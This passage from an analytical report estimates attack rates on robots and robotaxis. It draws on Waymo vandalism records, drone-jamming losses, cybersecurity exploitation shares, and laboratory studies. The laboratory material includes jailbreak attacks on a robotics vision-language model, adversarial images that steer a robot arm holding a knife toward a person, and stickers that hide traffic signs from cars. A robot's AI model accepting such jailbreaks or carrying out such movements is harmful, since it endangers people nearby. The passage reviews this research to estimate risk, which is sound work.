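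The 14 out of 40 does not show what share of people would attack a robot, because the volunteers had permission to drive it and the instructions told them to consider all possible routes. They received $5 for taking part and $10 if they finished within 60 seconds, which was impossible without a shortcut. The result on realism is more useful but still weak. Only 14 people saw the simulation, and none had been told that the robot might be a decoy, whereas an experienced intruder may check for one. Irvene and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for far-reaching conclusions.

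Even a realistic decoy would have to run for a long time to record a rare attack. If real attempts occurred at a rate of 0.01 per robot-year (an invented figure), about 300 physical robots would have to run for a year, or fewer for longer, to have a 95% chance of recording even one. They would also have to be exposed to the route attackers use. For credential stuffing, a better decoy than HoneyBot might be an ordinary shop-bought vacuum, registered with an email address and password that already appear in leaked lists. It could be left in an empty room with its camera on. Any login from outside would then be an attempt on a real product through its maker's own servers.

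## Vandalism, obstruction and signal jamming

Physical attacks on robots leave better records than remote attacks. A robotaxi's cameras film anyone who kicks it, and a van with slashed tyres needs repairs. Police, prosecutors and operators have released enough information to calculate rough attack rates for a few cities.

### Rocks and knives in Chandler

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, started its programme in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017. By the start of 2019 local police knew of at least 21 attacks on its vans, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019). People threw rocks, slashed tyres and threatened the staff inside with knives and a pipe. One man confronted a van with a handgun. Waymo said that only a handful of incidents had merited a police report, and called them "extremely rare".

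A Waymo spokesman said in a New York Times article, carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that the company's vans drove more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. At that pace, they would have driven about 18 million miles in two years, and 21 attacks would be about 1.2 per million miles. The true rate was probably higher, because the fleet is unlikely to have driven that much from the first day, and the mileage covers all of Arizona while the attack count covers only Chandler. Police also knew only about reported attacks, and the vans' emergency drivers told officers that Waymo preferred not to prosecute.

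Ahwatukee Foothills News' *Waymo endures accidents and harassment in Chandler* found at least 20 police callouts involving Waymo vans in the same suburb over 18 months to mid-2021. Some were attacks, such as the man who punched a van's side mirror out of place. Others were ordinary collisions, including one with a motorist who said the van ahead had "locked its brakes". Because this later count includes both, comparing it with the earlier 21 doesn't show whether hostility held steady.

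### Cones, knives and spray paint in San Francisco

Nobody has published a count of attempts in the traffic-cone campaign of July 2023, so its success rate can't be calculated. Fortune reports the nearest number, the 66 incidents that San Francisco's fire department had logged since May 2022, but those were the department's problems with driverless cars, not attacks on the cars. The campaign does show how easily obstruction works. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats a cone on the bonnet as a construction hazard that it can't pass. The chance that an attempt succeeds, *s*, must therefore have been close to 1 for people who got the cone into place.

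The records for 2024 are better. In February, people set fire to a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown during the Lunar New Year celebrations. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office charged one man with vandalising Waymo cars 17 times between 24 and 26 June, causing more than $400 of damage each time. The cars' cameras captured every incident. In September, a group spray-painted three Waymos in under two hours, one of them with a passenger inside, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024).

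That makes at least 21 attacks, if the charges are accurate. Waymo reported 13.5 million miles in San Francisco that year, so the rate was at least 1.6 attacks per million miles. But one man allegedly committed 17 of the 21, and without him the rate falls to 0.3. Extrapolating from only the three days of his alleged attacks would give more than 2,000 attacks a year.

This clustering makes the rate much less certain. If the 21 attacks were independent, the usual standard error would be √21, or about 5. When attacks come in bursts, a better approximation is the square root of the sum of the squared burst sizes. Here that is √(17² + 3² + 1²), or about 17, which is nearly as large as the count itself. As with the Ecovacs takeovers, a forecast depends mainly on how many people take up such attacks and how long they keep going.

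In August 2025 the San Francisco District Attorney's Office charged another man over four incidents. In one, he allegedly caved in the windshield of an occupied Waymo by jumping on it with both feet.

### The Los Angeles fires

In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, crowds in Los Angeles vandalised Waymo cars and burned at least four, according to press reports at the time. TIME collected several explanations for why the cars were targeted. Stopping cars is an old way of obstructing traffic, and some people on social media said protesters saw the vehicles, with their all-round cameras, as part of police surveillance. Los Angeles police had obtained footage from a Waymo for an earlier investigation.

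*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance paper, estimates that Waymo's driverless cars covered 25.7 million miles in Los Angeles between June 2025 and April 2026. Four burned cars over that distance is about 0.16 per million miles. The Los Angeles mileage is a better denominator than the 10 million paid rides that Fortune (2025) reported Waymo had passed shortly before the protests, because the ride total covers every city since the service began. The risk varied widely around this average, from extreme for a car near the protests to close to zero for one across town a month later.

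Fleet growth also distorts comparisons between years. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put more cars on the road (Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026)). The number of attacks could also triple because there are more cars, even if people are no more hostile. Waymo's national fleet grew from 3,067 vehicles in January 2026, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to nearly 4,000 by August (Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026)).

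### One man and his eggs in Denver

The newest figure comes from Denver, where Waymo began offering driverless rides in September 2026. A Waymo investigator told police that the company had "approximately 30 recorded incidents" in which the same man threw eggs at its cars and put cones in front of them (Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*). He drove a Toyota Corolla from a fleet that leases cars to Lyft drivers, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove one.

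Waymo runs more than 100 vehicles in Denver. If 100 of them were in service from 1 September until the story spread in late November, they would have accumulated about 24 robot-years, and 30 attacks would be roughly 1.2 per robot-year. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the whole fleet drives roughly 4 million miles a week, which is about 1,000 miles per car for 4,000 cars. At that pace, the 100 Denver cars would have driven some 1.25 million miles, giving a rate of about 24 attacks per million miles.

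This is twenty times the Chandler figure, but Chandler's count comes from police records and the 30 Denver incidents come from Waymo's own log. The company authorised its investigators to report only seven of the 30 to police, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Seven attacks would be 5.6 per million miles, the fairer comparison with Chandler. The remaining gap may reflect one man's persistence more than conditions in Denver. Spread over the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo drove nationally in those weeks, his 30 attacks come to 0.6 per million, but nobody has counted the attacks by other people.

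Even the cost of the eggings is unclear. Jalopnik puts it at about $2,000 in total, but Cuthbertson reports cleaning costs of $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which could bring the total to as much as $60,000. Prosecutors saw no damage and therefore no crime. The eggings can still count as successful attacks in a safety estimate, because the man trapped the cars and Waymo had to take them out of service.

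### Attacks with passengers inside

A robotaxi won't drive at a person standing close to it, so an attacker can hold it in place by staying there. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes and screamed at the three passengers for "giving money to a robot" (SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026)). Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside and didn't take remote control. When the man stepped far enough away, the car drove off by itself.

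In May another San Francisco passenger, Sherman Watson, spent about ten minutes in an immobilised Waymo while two people shattered the windshield in front of him. He later asked Waymo for the video, and the company refused, according to SFist's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026).

Cases like these suggest that obstruction can be harmful. The car stops to avoid hitting people in its way, which also prevents its passengers from escaping in it, so the chance of harm, *h*, depends largely on what the attacker does next. A more aggressive car might get its passengers away, but it might also hit the attacker or a bystander. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo and tried to open its doors. Its passenger told the New York Times that he had nevertheless felt safer than with a human driver, who might have panicked and made him hand over his phone or wallet.

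### Attacks in crash reports

US companies must report certain crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA, and a few of the reports describe attacks. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one of them, a driver appears to have hit a Waymo on purpose. His SUV cut the car off, backed into it, pulled forward and backed into it again. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period, which gives a rate of about 0.01 serious rammings per million miles. With only one case, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

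Less serious attacks appear in the reports inconsistently. In July 2022 a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, jumped onto the hood of a Waymo and broke the windshield with his body. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the filing, in which Waymo said it reported the event because it was "notable". Waymo listed the other party as "Other, see Narrative", so a search by category would not find the attack. In a California report from July 2024, Waymo described a cyclist who touched a stationary car, dropped his bicycle and fell. The company suspected the contact was intentional and wasn't sure there had been an impact, but it reported the event partly because a media report had alleged a crash.

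A count from these narratives would therefore include some attacks that caused no crash but miss most such attacks, including eggings, which don't belong in a crash database. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* puts the rate of all reported Waymo crashes in four cities at 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles, well below the estimated rate of eggings in Denver.

| Place and period | What the count covers | Attacks | Million miles | Attacks per million miles |
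|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler, 2017–18 | Known to police | At least 21 | Up to about 18 | At least 1.2 |
| San Francisco, 2024 | Criminal charges and press reports | At least 21 | 13.5 | At least 1.6 |
| Los Angeles, June 2025 to April 2026 | Cars burned in the June protests | At least 4 | About 25.7 | At least 0.16 |
| Denver, September to November 2026 | One man, from Waymo's records | About 30 | About 1.25 | About 24 |
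| United States, August 2025 to March 2026 | Rammings with an injury or airbag | 1 | More than 100 | About 0.01 |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, mostly because they measure different things. The last row is the best starting point for estimating the chance of a serious collision, and the Denver rate is the best one for budgeting for cleaning.

### Robots within reach of pedestrians

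Robots that move at walking pace among people probably attract more abuse per hour than cars do. For *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues let a social robot roam a Japanese shopping mall where they had already seen children obstruct, kick and punch it. Over 13 days they obtained usable interviews from 23 children who had seriously abused it. Most said they did it because they were curious about how the robot would react or because they enjoyed abusing it, and about half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing.

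That is at least 1.8 abusers a day for one robot, or roughly 500 times the Denver rate per vehicle. The figure is a minimum because it excludes children who gave no usable interview. But the researchers picked a place where they expected abuse, and the robot was there for a study, so it wasn't deployed in the sense used here. Adults rarely joined in. The rate may be similar for a delivery robot that passes a primary school at three o'clock, but it is probably lower for one that works at night on an office campus.

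Adults attack security robots for other reasons. In April 2017, police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man on suspicion of knocking over a Knightscope K5 security robot that was patrolling a car park. A single arrest shows that such attacks happen, but calculating a rate would also require the number of hours that similar robots had patrolled undisturbed.

### Jammed drones in Ukraine

Jamming a drone is also a crude attack, since it takes a strong transmitter but doesn't require a software flaw. The best-known loss figures come from the war in Ukraine. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) estimates, using data from Ukraine's General Staff, that about 90% of the drones Ukraine used between February and July 2022 were lost, and that a quadcopter survived about three flights on average. That implies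 a loss on roughly one flight in three.

*Meatgrinder*, a May 2023 study by Watling and Reynolds for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month. It described Russian jamming systems along the whole front, with about one major system every 10 kilometres. In February 2025, their *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. A pilot steers these small drones by live video, usually on a one-way flight.

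None of these figures isolates jamming. They include drones that failed because soldiers shot them down, pilots made mistakes or cheap parts broke, so the totals are closer to an upper limit on losses to jamming than to a measurement of them.

Even a perfect count of jammed drones in the war would be a poor guide to civilian use. Near the front, trained crews run powerful jammers day and night, so almost every flight faces a jamming attempt, whereas hardly any flight over a suburb does. A civilian delivery company that lost a drone on one in three flights would soon go out of business. Wartime data can help estimate *s*, the chance that a strong jammer defeats a particular radio link, but is almost no help in estimating *a*, the number of attempts, in peacetime. Wartime estimates of *s* also go out of date quickly, because both armies keep changing frequencies and now fly some drones on fibre-optic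 cables that radio jamming can't affect.

### Eggs and stolen certificates in the same unit

The rate of the Denver eggings, 1.2 attacks per robot-year, was about 100,000 times the upper limit for publicly visible takeovers of Shark vacuums. The flaw in those vacuums had about 260,000 robot-years of exposure and no publicly known criminal use. By the calculation used for the decoy robots, if such takeovers had been more common than about one per 87,000 robot-years, the chance of seeing none would have been below 5%.

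San Francisco is a fairer comparison than Denver, which is an extreme case. A robotaxi that drives 1,000 miles a week covers 52,000 miles a year, so San Francisco's 1.6 attacks per million miles becomes about 0.08 per robot-year. That is still some 7,000 times the limit for takeovers of the vacuums. Allowing for takeovers that never became public narrows the gap further. If only 1% became public, the limit would be a hundred times higher, and the San Francisco rate would be about 70 times that new limit.

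Takeovers may not stay rare, and they can't be estimated as a fixed fraction of vandalism, because the two kinds of attack require different skills. Anyone can throw eggs at a robotaxi, but extracting a certificate from a robot vacuum takes skill and patience. Better policing might stop the man in Denver without affecting an intruder in another country. Vandalism may be evidence of motive, since a programmer can resent robotaxis as much as a driver does, but it isn't evidence of whether a manufacturer's servers have a flaw.

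Vandalism also has to be repeated for each robot, while a remote attack can reach many at once. The man in Denver had to find, block and egg each car separately, so 30 attacks took him weeks. If one person had taken over every Shark vacuum that responded to the probe, the rate for those vacuums would have risen from zero to 2.6 per robot-year (673,816 ÷ 260,000), more than twice the rate in Denver.

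## What laboratory success rates say about robots in use

Public records describe many attacks with eggs and traffic cones but hardly any with jailbreaks or doctored camera images. Most of the numbers for jailbreaks and doctored images come from experiments, which report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. This rate depends heavily on how the experimenters set up the test, so it may not be a good estimate of *s*, the chance that an attempt on a deployed robot succeeds.

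### What goes into a success rate

The success rate measured in a laboratory can change by tens of percentage points with any one of several choices about how to run the test. For example, a team testing how easily someone could make a kitchen robot move a knife towards a person has to choose whether to attack a robot on sale, a robot in a laboratory or just the AI model that would control one. It also has to decide how much the attacker knows, how many tries count as one attempt and who judges whether the attack worked.

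In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal values and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output. A black-box attacker lacks this access and often designs the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the real one. Papers use these labels inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes one paper whose white-box attacker has the training data and another whose white-box attacker doesn't. One of the black-box attackers it quotes has ready-made models for the same task.

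In most research on deceiving cameras, the attacker has a lot of help. Li and colleagues' survey lists 29 attacks on robot vision, and 20 of them are white-box, meaning that the attacker has access to the model's internals. Only six are black-box attacks in which the attacker changes something in the physical scene instead of editing the image file. Three of those six were tested in simulators.

The reported success rate also depends on how many tries each attempt allows. If a prompt works one time in ten and the tries are independent, a team that scores every try separately will report 10%, while a team that counts an attempt as successful if any of ten tries works will report 65%.

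### Jailbreaks that end in "okay"

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reran two sets of robot jailbreaks from 2024, RoboPAIR and BadRobot, on Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a recent Google model for robots. It used 590 images of scenes that a robot or driverless car might see, each paired with a harmful request and a harmless one. An attack modified the harmful request, and the model had to answer "okay" or "deny". Every "okay" counted as a successful attack.

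The table shows the results without any added defence. The averages are calculated from the published results for each of the six image sets.

| Attack | Lowest rate on any image set | Highest rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRobot, conceptual deception | 29% | 99% | 75% |
| RoboPAIR | 17% | 81% | 56% |
| BadRobot, contextual jailbreak | 1% | 47% | 22% |
| BadRobot, safety misalignment | 1% | 30% | 9% |

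In a separate test with no attack, the same model accepted about 12% of the harmful requests, so the safety misalignment attack did slightly worse than asking directly. Even its best result, 30%, may include requests the model would have accepted anyway, so an attack success rate means little without this baseline.

Success rates also depend on the choice of requests. Against the same model, the conceptual deception attack succeeded 99% of the time on one set of images of robot arms at work and 29% on another. Another AI model had written most of the requests, and nobody knows which set is closer to what a real attacker would ask for.

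Defences didn't consistently reduce attack success rates. RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against safety rules, cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31% on the image set that Yeke and colleagues built, but conceptual deception still succeeded 94% of the time. A safety prompt from Google cut conceptual deception's success rate from 29% to 8% on one set, but with the same prompt, RoboPAIR's success rate on driving scenes rose from 70% to 82%.

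No robot moved in any of these tests. A model that answers "okay" still has to produce a workable plan, and the robot has to carry it out without a collision sensor or speed limit stopping it. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the model one still image per request, whereas a working robot receives a continuous stream of images and might respond differently as the scene changes.

These attacks also assume that the attacker can give the robot instructions. The owner of a household robot is the person best placed to do that. The 75% average is therefore more relevant to misuse by owners, or to robots that take requests from the public, than to a stranger trying to gain access to a robot in someone's home.

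### Altered images and a robot arm with a knife

Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring movement, because they counted an attack as successful when it broke a safety limit. They attacked two fairly small vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The tests used nine simulated tabletop tasks, such as cutting an apple or putting a cup on a plate. In each video frame, their program chose a harmful direction for the arm and then altered the pixels to make the model move it that way.

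The attack succeeded 56% of the time on average, but the rate for individual tasks ranged from 10% to 100%. The paper's summary figures need checking before reuse, because it gives an average of 52% for the most serious category, in which the robot handles a dangerous tool, while the six results it lists for that category average 72%.

Those figures are for an attacker with full knowledge of the control model. When Huang and colleagues designed the attack on a substitute model, success against one of the two models fell from 50% to 10%. Attacks that used full knowledge but pushed the arm in random directions had also succeeded 10% of the time, so the attack seems to have lost most of its advantage. The 10% figure is imprecise because they ran 20 test sequences per task, and two successes in 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%.

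In 4 of 10 trials on a real arm holding a knife, the attack made the arm point the knife at a nearby person and approach. These trials show that the resulting movements are dangerous on real hardware. But they used recorded sequences that were altered and then replayed on the robot, so they don't show that an attacker could alter a live camera feed in time.

To do that, an attacker would have to tamper with the camera, the robot's memory or its connection to the cloud. Someone with that much access to a deployed robot may have easier options, such as sending it movement commands. The attack also needed about 240 example sequences for each task and worked poorly on tasks it hadn't been trained for.

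### Published attacks on cars that people can buy

Traffic-sign recognition is a better test, because researchers have tried published attacks on products already on the road. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial system, but one such result doesn't show how vulnerable other systems are.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands. They reproduced three published methods for making stickers that hide a sign from a camera. The cars' software is secret, so they designed each sticker to work against one of two publicly available recognition models and hoped it would also work on the cars.

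The team tested the cars on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign, with three runs for every combination of car, sign and sticker. An attack counted as a success if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Remembers signs? | Stickers that hid the stop sign | Stickers that hid the speed limit sign |
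|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | No | 0 of 6 | Doesn't read this sign |
| Car 2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | Yes | Doesn't read this sign | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | Yes | Doesn't read this sign | 0 of 6 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks moved from one model to another.

The published figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, had fooled one unidentified car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars here. A method with a reported rate of 18.9% produced a sticker that hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. Laboratory rates are too high on average, but they are not an upper limit for products in use, because a particular product can be more vulnerable than the model in the paper.

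Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. They held up a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars remembered the sign until they had passed the spot. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work for the whole approach, because the car remembers the sign after a single glimpse. The same memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, which only has to fool the car once.

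Suppose the car has *m* separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack fools it with probability *x* each time. If the chances are independent, then:

- a hidden sign stays hidden with probability x^m
- a fake sign registers at least once with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. The usual method of averaging over video frames would give 50% for both.

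Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to rescore the three published methods. On the models the stickers were designed to fool, the average success rates fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%. On six other models, the average for all three methods fell from 39% to 13%. For a method that can either hide a sign or fake one, the rescored rate on other models was 12% for hiding and 64% for faking. But Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the 6.67% doesn't cover fake signs.

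Memory can't be the whole explanation. Car 1 doesn't remember signs but resisted all six stickers, and the only car that failed does remember them. The cars' recognition models may differ too much from the public ones for most stickers to work on them. The calculation also assumes that a sticker's success at one distance is independent of its success at the next, which seems unlikely for the same sticker in the same light. If a sticker tends to work either throughout the approach or not at all, memory protects the car less than the formula implies.

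It is also uncertain how far the result applies beyond these four cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that it covers at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. They drove at 5 mph in good light and measured what the car displayed, and a driver who sees the stop sign can still brake. None of the four cars was a robotaxi, and the test signs stood on a parking roof, where no map shows a sign, so we can't tell from these tests how a vehicle that also checks signs against a map would behave.

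### From 90% in a paper to the street

Suppose a paper reports that a printed pattern fools a delivery robot's camera in 90% of trials. On the street, the attacker manages to get the pattern in front of the robot in 25% of attempts. The light and viewing angle are suitable in half of those cases, and 40% of the robots still run the vulnerable software. All four numbers are invented. Multiplying them gives

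0.9 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.045

so a 90% attack in the laboratory succeeds about 4.5% of the time in use.

This method is easy to misuse. Each factor has to be the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do, and it has to account for a competent attacker choosing a sunny day and a robot with old software. The experimental result may also reflect some of the factors already. Wang and colleagues' 6.67% comes from real cars with unknown software, so reducing it again for unknown software would count the same obstacle twice.

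The 25% for access may belong in *a* instead of *s*. A person who prints a pattern but never finds a robot arguably hasn't attempted an attack, and if *a* doesn't count him, *s* shouldn't include the 25%.

### Retrying and choosing the weakest robot

A low success rate is less reassuring when attackers can try again. If *s* is 0.05 and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

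1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. This doesn't make the attack rate higher than *a* × *s* implies, because 20 tries at 5% produce one success on average. It does mean that one persistent person is more likely than not to succeed. As with the password guesses, *s* = 0.64 belongs with a count of whole campaigns and *s* = 0.05 with a count of single tries.

The independence assumption is doubtful for stickers and similar attacks. In the car tests, each combination either succeeded in all three trials or failed in all three. If a certain pattern always fools 5% of robots and never fools the rest, showing it to the same robot 20 times still gives only a 5% chance of success. Trying it once on each of 20 unrelated models gives a 64% chance of fooling at least one. Twenty robots with identical software would probably all respond the same way, so the attacker would fool all of them or none.

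Trying different stickers helps, but less than the formula predicts. At 6.67% per sticker, six independent tries would succeed at least once about 34% of the time. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the six stickers succeeded against only one of the five pairings of car and sign, or 20%. Five pairings are too few to be conclusive, but we would expect a lower rate like this if some products are generally weak and others generally strong. Extra computing effort can also bring diminishing gains, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found when its attack tested more candidate changes at each step.

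Choosing the target can matter more than repeating the attack. An attacker who knew that Car 2's stop-sign recognition was weak would succeed with a third of the stickers, five times the overall rate. An attacker who also knew which sticker to use could expect to succeed nearly every time under the same conditions. Attackers can learn this in private by buying the same model and practising on it, as the researcher who found the Shark flaw did with his own vacuums. Their failures in practice don't count as attempts on a deployed robot, so *s* for the eventual attack could be close to 1.

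Some attacks are also much quicker to retry than others. A jailbreak prompt takes seconds to reword, but Wang and colleagues took more than two hours to test 14 signs on one car, three times each, even though no one else was using the roof.

### Do real attackers use these methods?

All this matters less if attackers prefer simpler methods, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. They then examined a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and those in a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

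In a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, the winners needed 320 queries to the detectors and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied on knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Research papers often measure the effort behind an attack in queries, but a real attacker's time and skill also cost money. Counting only queries would make the winners' attack look easier than the third-placed team's, even though it may have taken longer.

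People who want to disrupt robots seem to have easier options than the attacks tested in laboratories. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag, which works on every brand of car and on human drivers. The known cases fit this pattern, since people have stopped robotaxis with traffic cones, and Ecovacs blamed takeovers of its vacuums on reused passwords.

The evidence from phishing is weaker when applied to robots, because a phisher wants to get past a filter and has thousands of chances. The lack of recorded incidents also doesn't show that none happened. If a sticker made a car miss a speed limit sign, for example, the owner would probably blame the car. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, and write that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

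Later papers add little direct evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, even against working products, which makes those attacks demonstrations by the definitions used here. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detectors, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it shouldn't count as an independent finding.

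Attackers can also produce adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* suggests that they could make random changes and keep whichever works best. Jailbreaks are simpler still, because they can work through wording alone and an attacker can copy a published prompt. Yeke and colleagues released their code and jailbreak prompts so that others could test defences, whereas Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three sticker attacks because nobody had published the code. A preference for simple methods is therefore a reason to expect few attacks with printed stickers, but not to expect few jailbreaks.

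## Rates borrowed from cybersecurity

Experiments help estimate how often attacks succeed, but not how often people attempt them. Three Ecovacs takeovers are too few to give a reliable rate for remote attacks. An analyst can try to estimate the missing rates from a reference class, a set of better-measured cases that resemble attacks on robots.

An analyst borrows a rate by choosing a reference class, working out what it has in common with robots, applying its rate to robots and widening the range for each difference. Analysts can easily skip the last step, though it usually contributes much of the uncertainty. Published software flaws are a good class to start with because several organisations track which ones attackers use.

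### How many published flaws attackers use

Most publicly reported software flaws get a number in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). On 30 April 2026, CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) listed 1,585 of the 347,296 CVEs, or 0.46%, according to *threatbook* (7h3ram, 2026), a personal dashboard of security data.

CISA's catalogue misses many exploited flaws. The security company VulnCheck keeps a longer list and puts real vulnerable machines online to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, these machines recorded attacks through 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). From all its sources, VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those six months. The company sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing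 that the free catalogue is incomplete.

The widely quoted claim that the catalogue misses 88% of exploits is weaker evidence. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* says Miggo Security looked for open-source flaws with published exploit code and checked whether CISA listed them. Published code may never have been used against a real target, and it may not work. CIO Dive notes that VulnCheck found that much of the AI-generated exploit code from 2025 didn't work.

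Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found exploitation activity for about 6% of 237,687 published software vulnerabilities (CVEs). *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives a similar range of 5% to 7%. For 2025 alone, Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 256 exploited vulnerabilities among more than 48,000, or about 0.5%.

| Source | What it compares | Share |
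|---|---|---|
| 7h3ram | CISA's catalogue with all CVEs, April 2026 | 0.46% |
| Hive Pro | Flaws exploited in 2025 with CVEs published in 2025 | 0.5% |
| Garrity | Newly exploited flaws with new CVEs, first half of 2026 | 1.4% |
| Cyentia | Flaws ever seen under attack with all CVEs in the study | 6% |

The rates differ partly because sources count different numbers of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) lists 884 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, more than three times Hive Pro's count for that year. The shares also cover different periods. Cyentia's includes attacks that came years after a flaw was published, while Garrity's divides the number of flaws newly exploited in one year, including older flaws, by the number of new CVEs that year.

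The number of new CVEs is also rising so fast that a recent figure for the share exploited may already be out of date. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* shows 17,004 new CVEs in October 2026, up from 4,235 in October 2025. If attackers had begun exploiting flaws at the same pace as in early 2026, about 82 a month, the share for October would have been about 0.5% instead of 1.4%. An analyst who borrowed the lower share would conclude that attacks had become rarer, even though attackers were exploiting just as many flaws as before.

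### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. A severity score, which runs from 0 to 10, instead describes how much damage a flaw could do and how easy it is to exploit.

A flaw's severity and its likelihood of being attacked can differ greatly for robots. Vulners, a search engine for security flaws, lists one in LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, with a severity between 9.8 and 10 but an EPSS score of only 0.00162. That score means a 0.16% chance of attack within a month, or about 2% within a year if it stays the same.

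EPSS works fairly well for ordinary software. According to Cyentia, a company that fixed every flaw with a score of at least 0.1 would have fixed 80% of the flaws that attackers went on to use, and half of its fixes would have been for such flaws. But EPSS is trained on attacks that its contributors observe, and their sensors probably cover many more web servers than robots. A low score for a robot flaw may therefore mean that nobody is watching for attacks.

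### Applying the share to 255 robot flaws

General lists of security flaws cover robots poorly, as Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) argued in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*. Their database was an early attempt at a separate list for robots. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a new database with help from the security firm VicOne. It covers robots, drones and the AI software they use.

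Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 255 of its records describe flaws in robots. An attacker could use 167 of these flaws over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a record of attacks. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the robot flaws, or about half, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software.

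If attackers exploited robot flaws as often as other flaws, about 1.2 of the 255 would have been exploited at CISA's share (255 × 0.0046) and about 15 at Cyentia's (255 × 0.06). For the 81 flaws that could affect safety, the range would be 0.4 to 5. These two shares suit the database better than Garrity's 1.4% because they, like the database, cover flaws accumulated over many years.

The range should then widen for the differences between robots and ordinary software. The multipliers below are invented.

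| Difference | Low multiplier | High multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Robots offer thieves less money | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fewer robot flaws have a fix | 1 | 2 |
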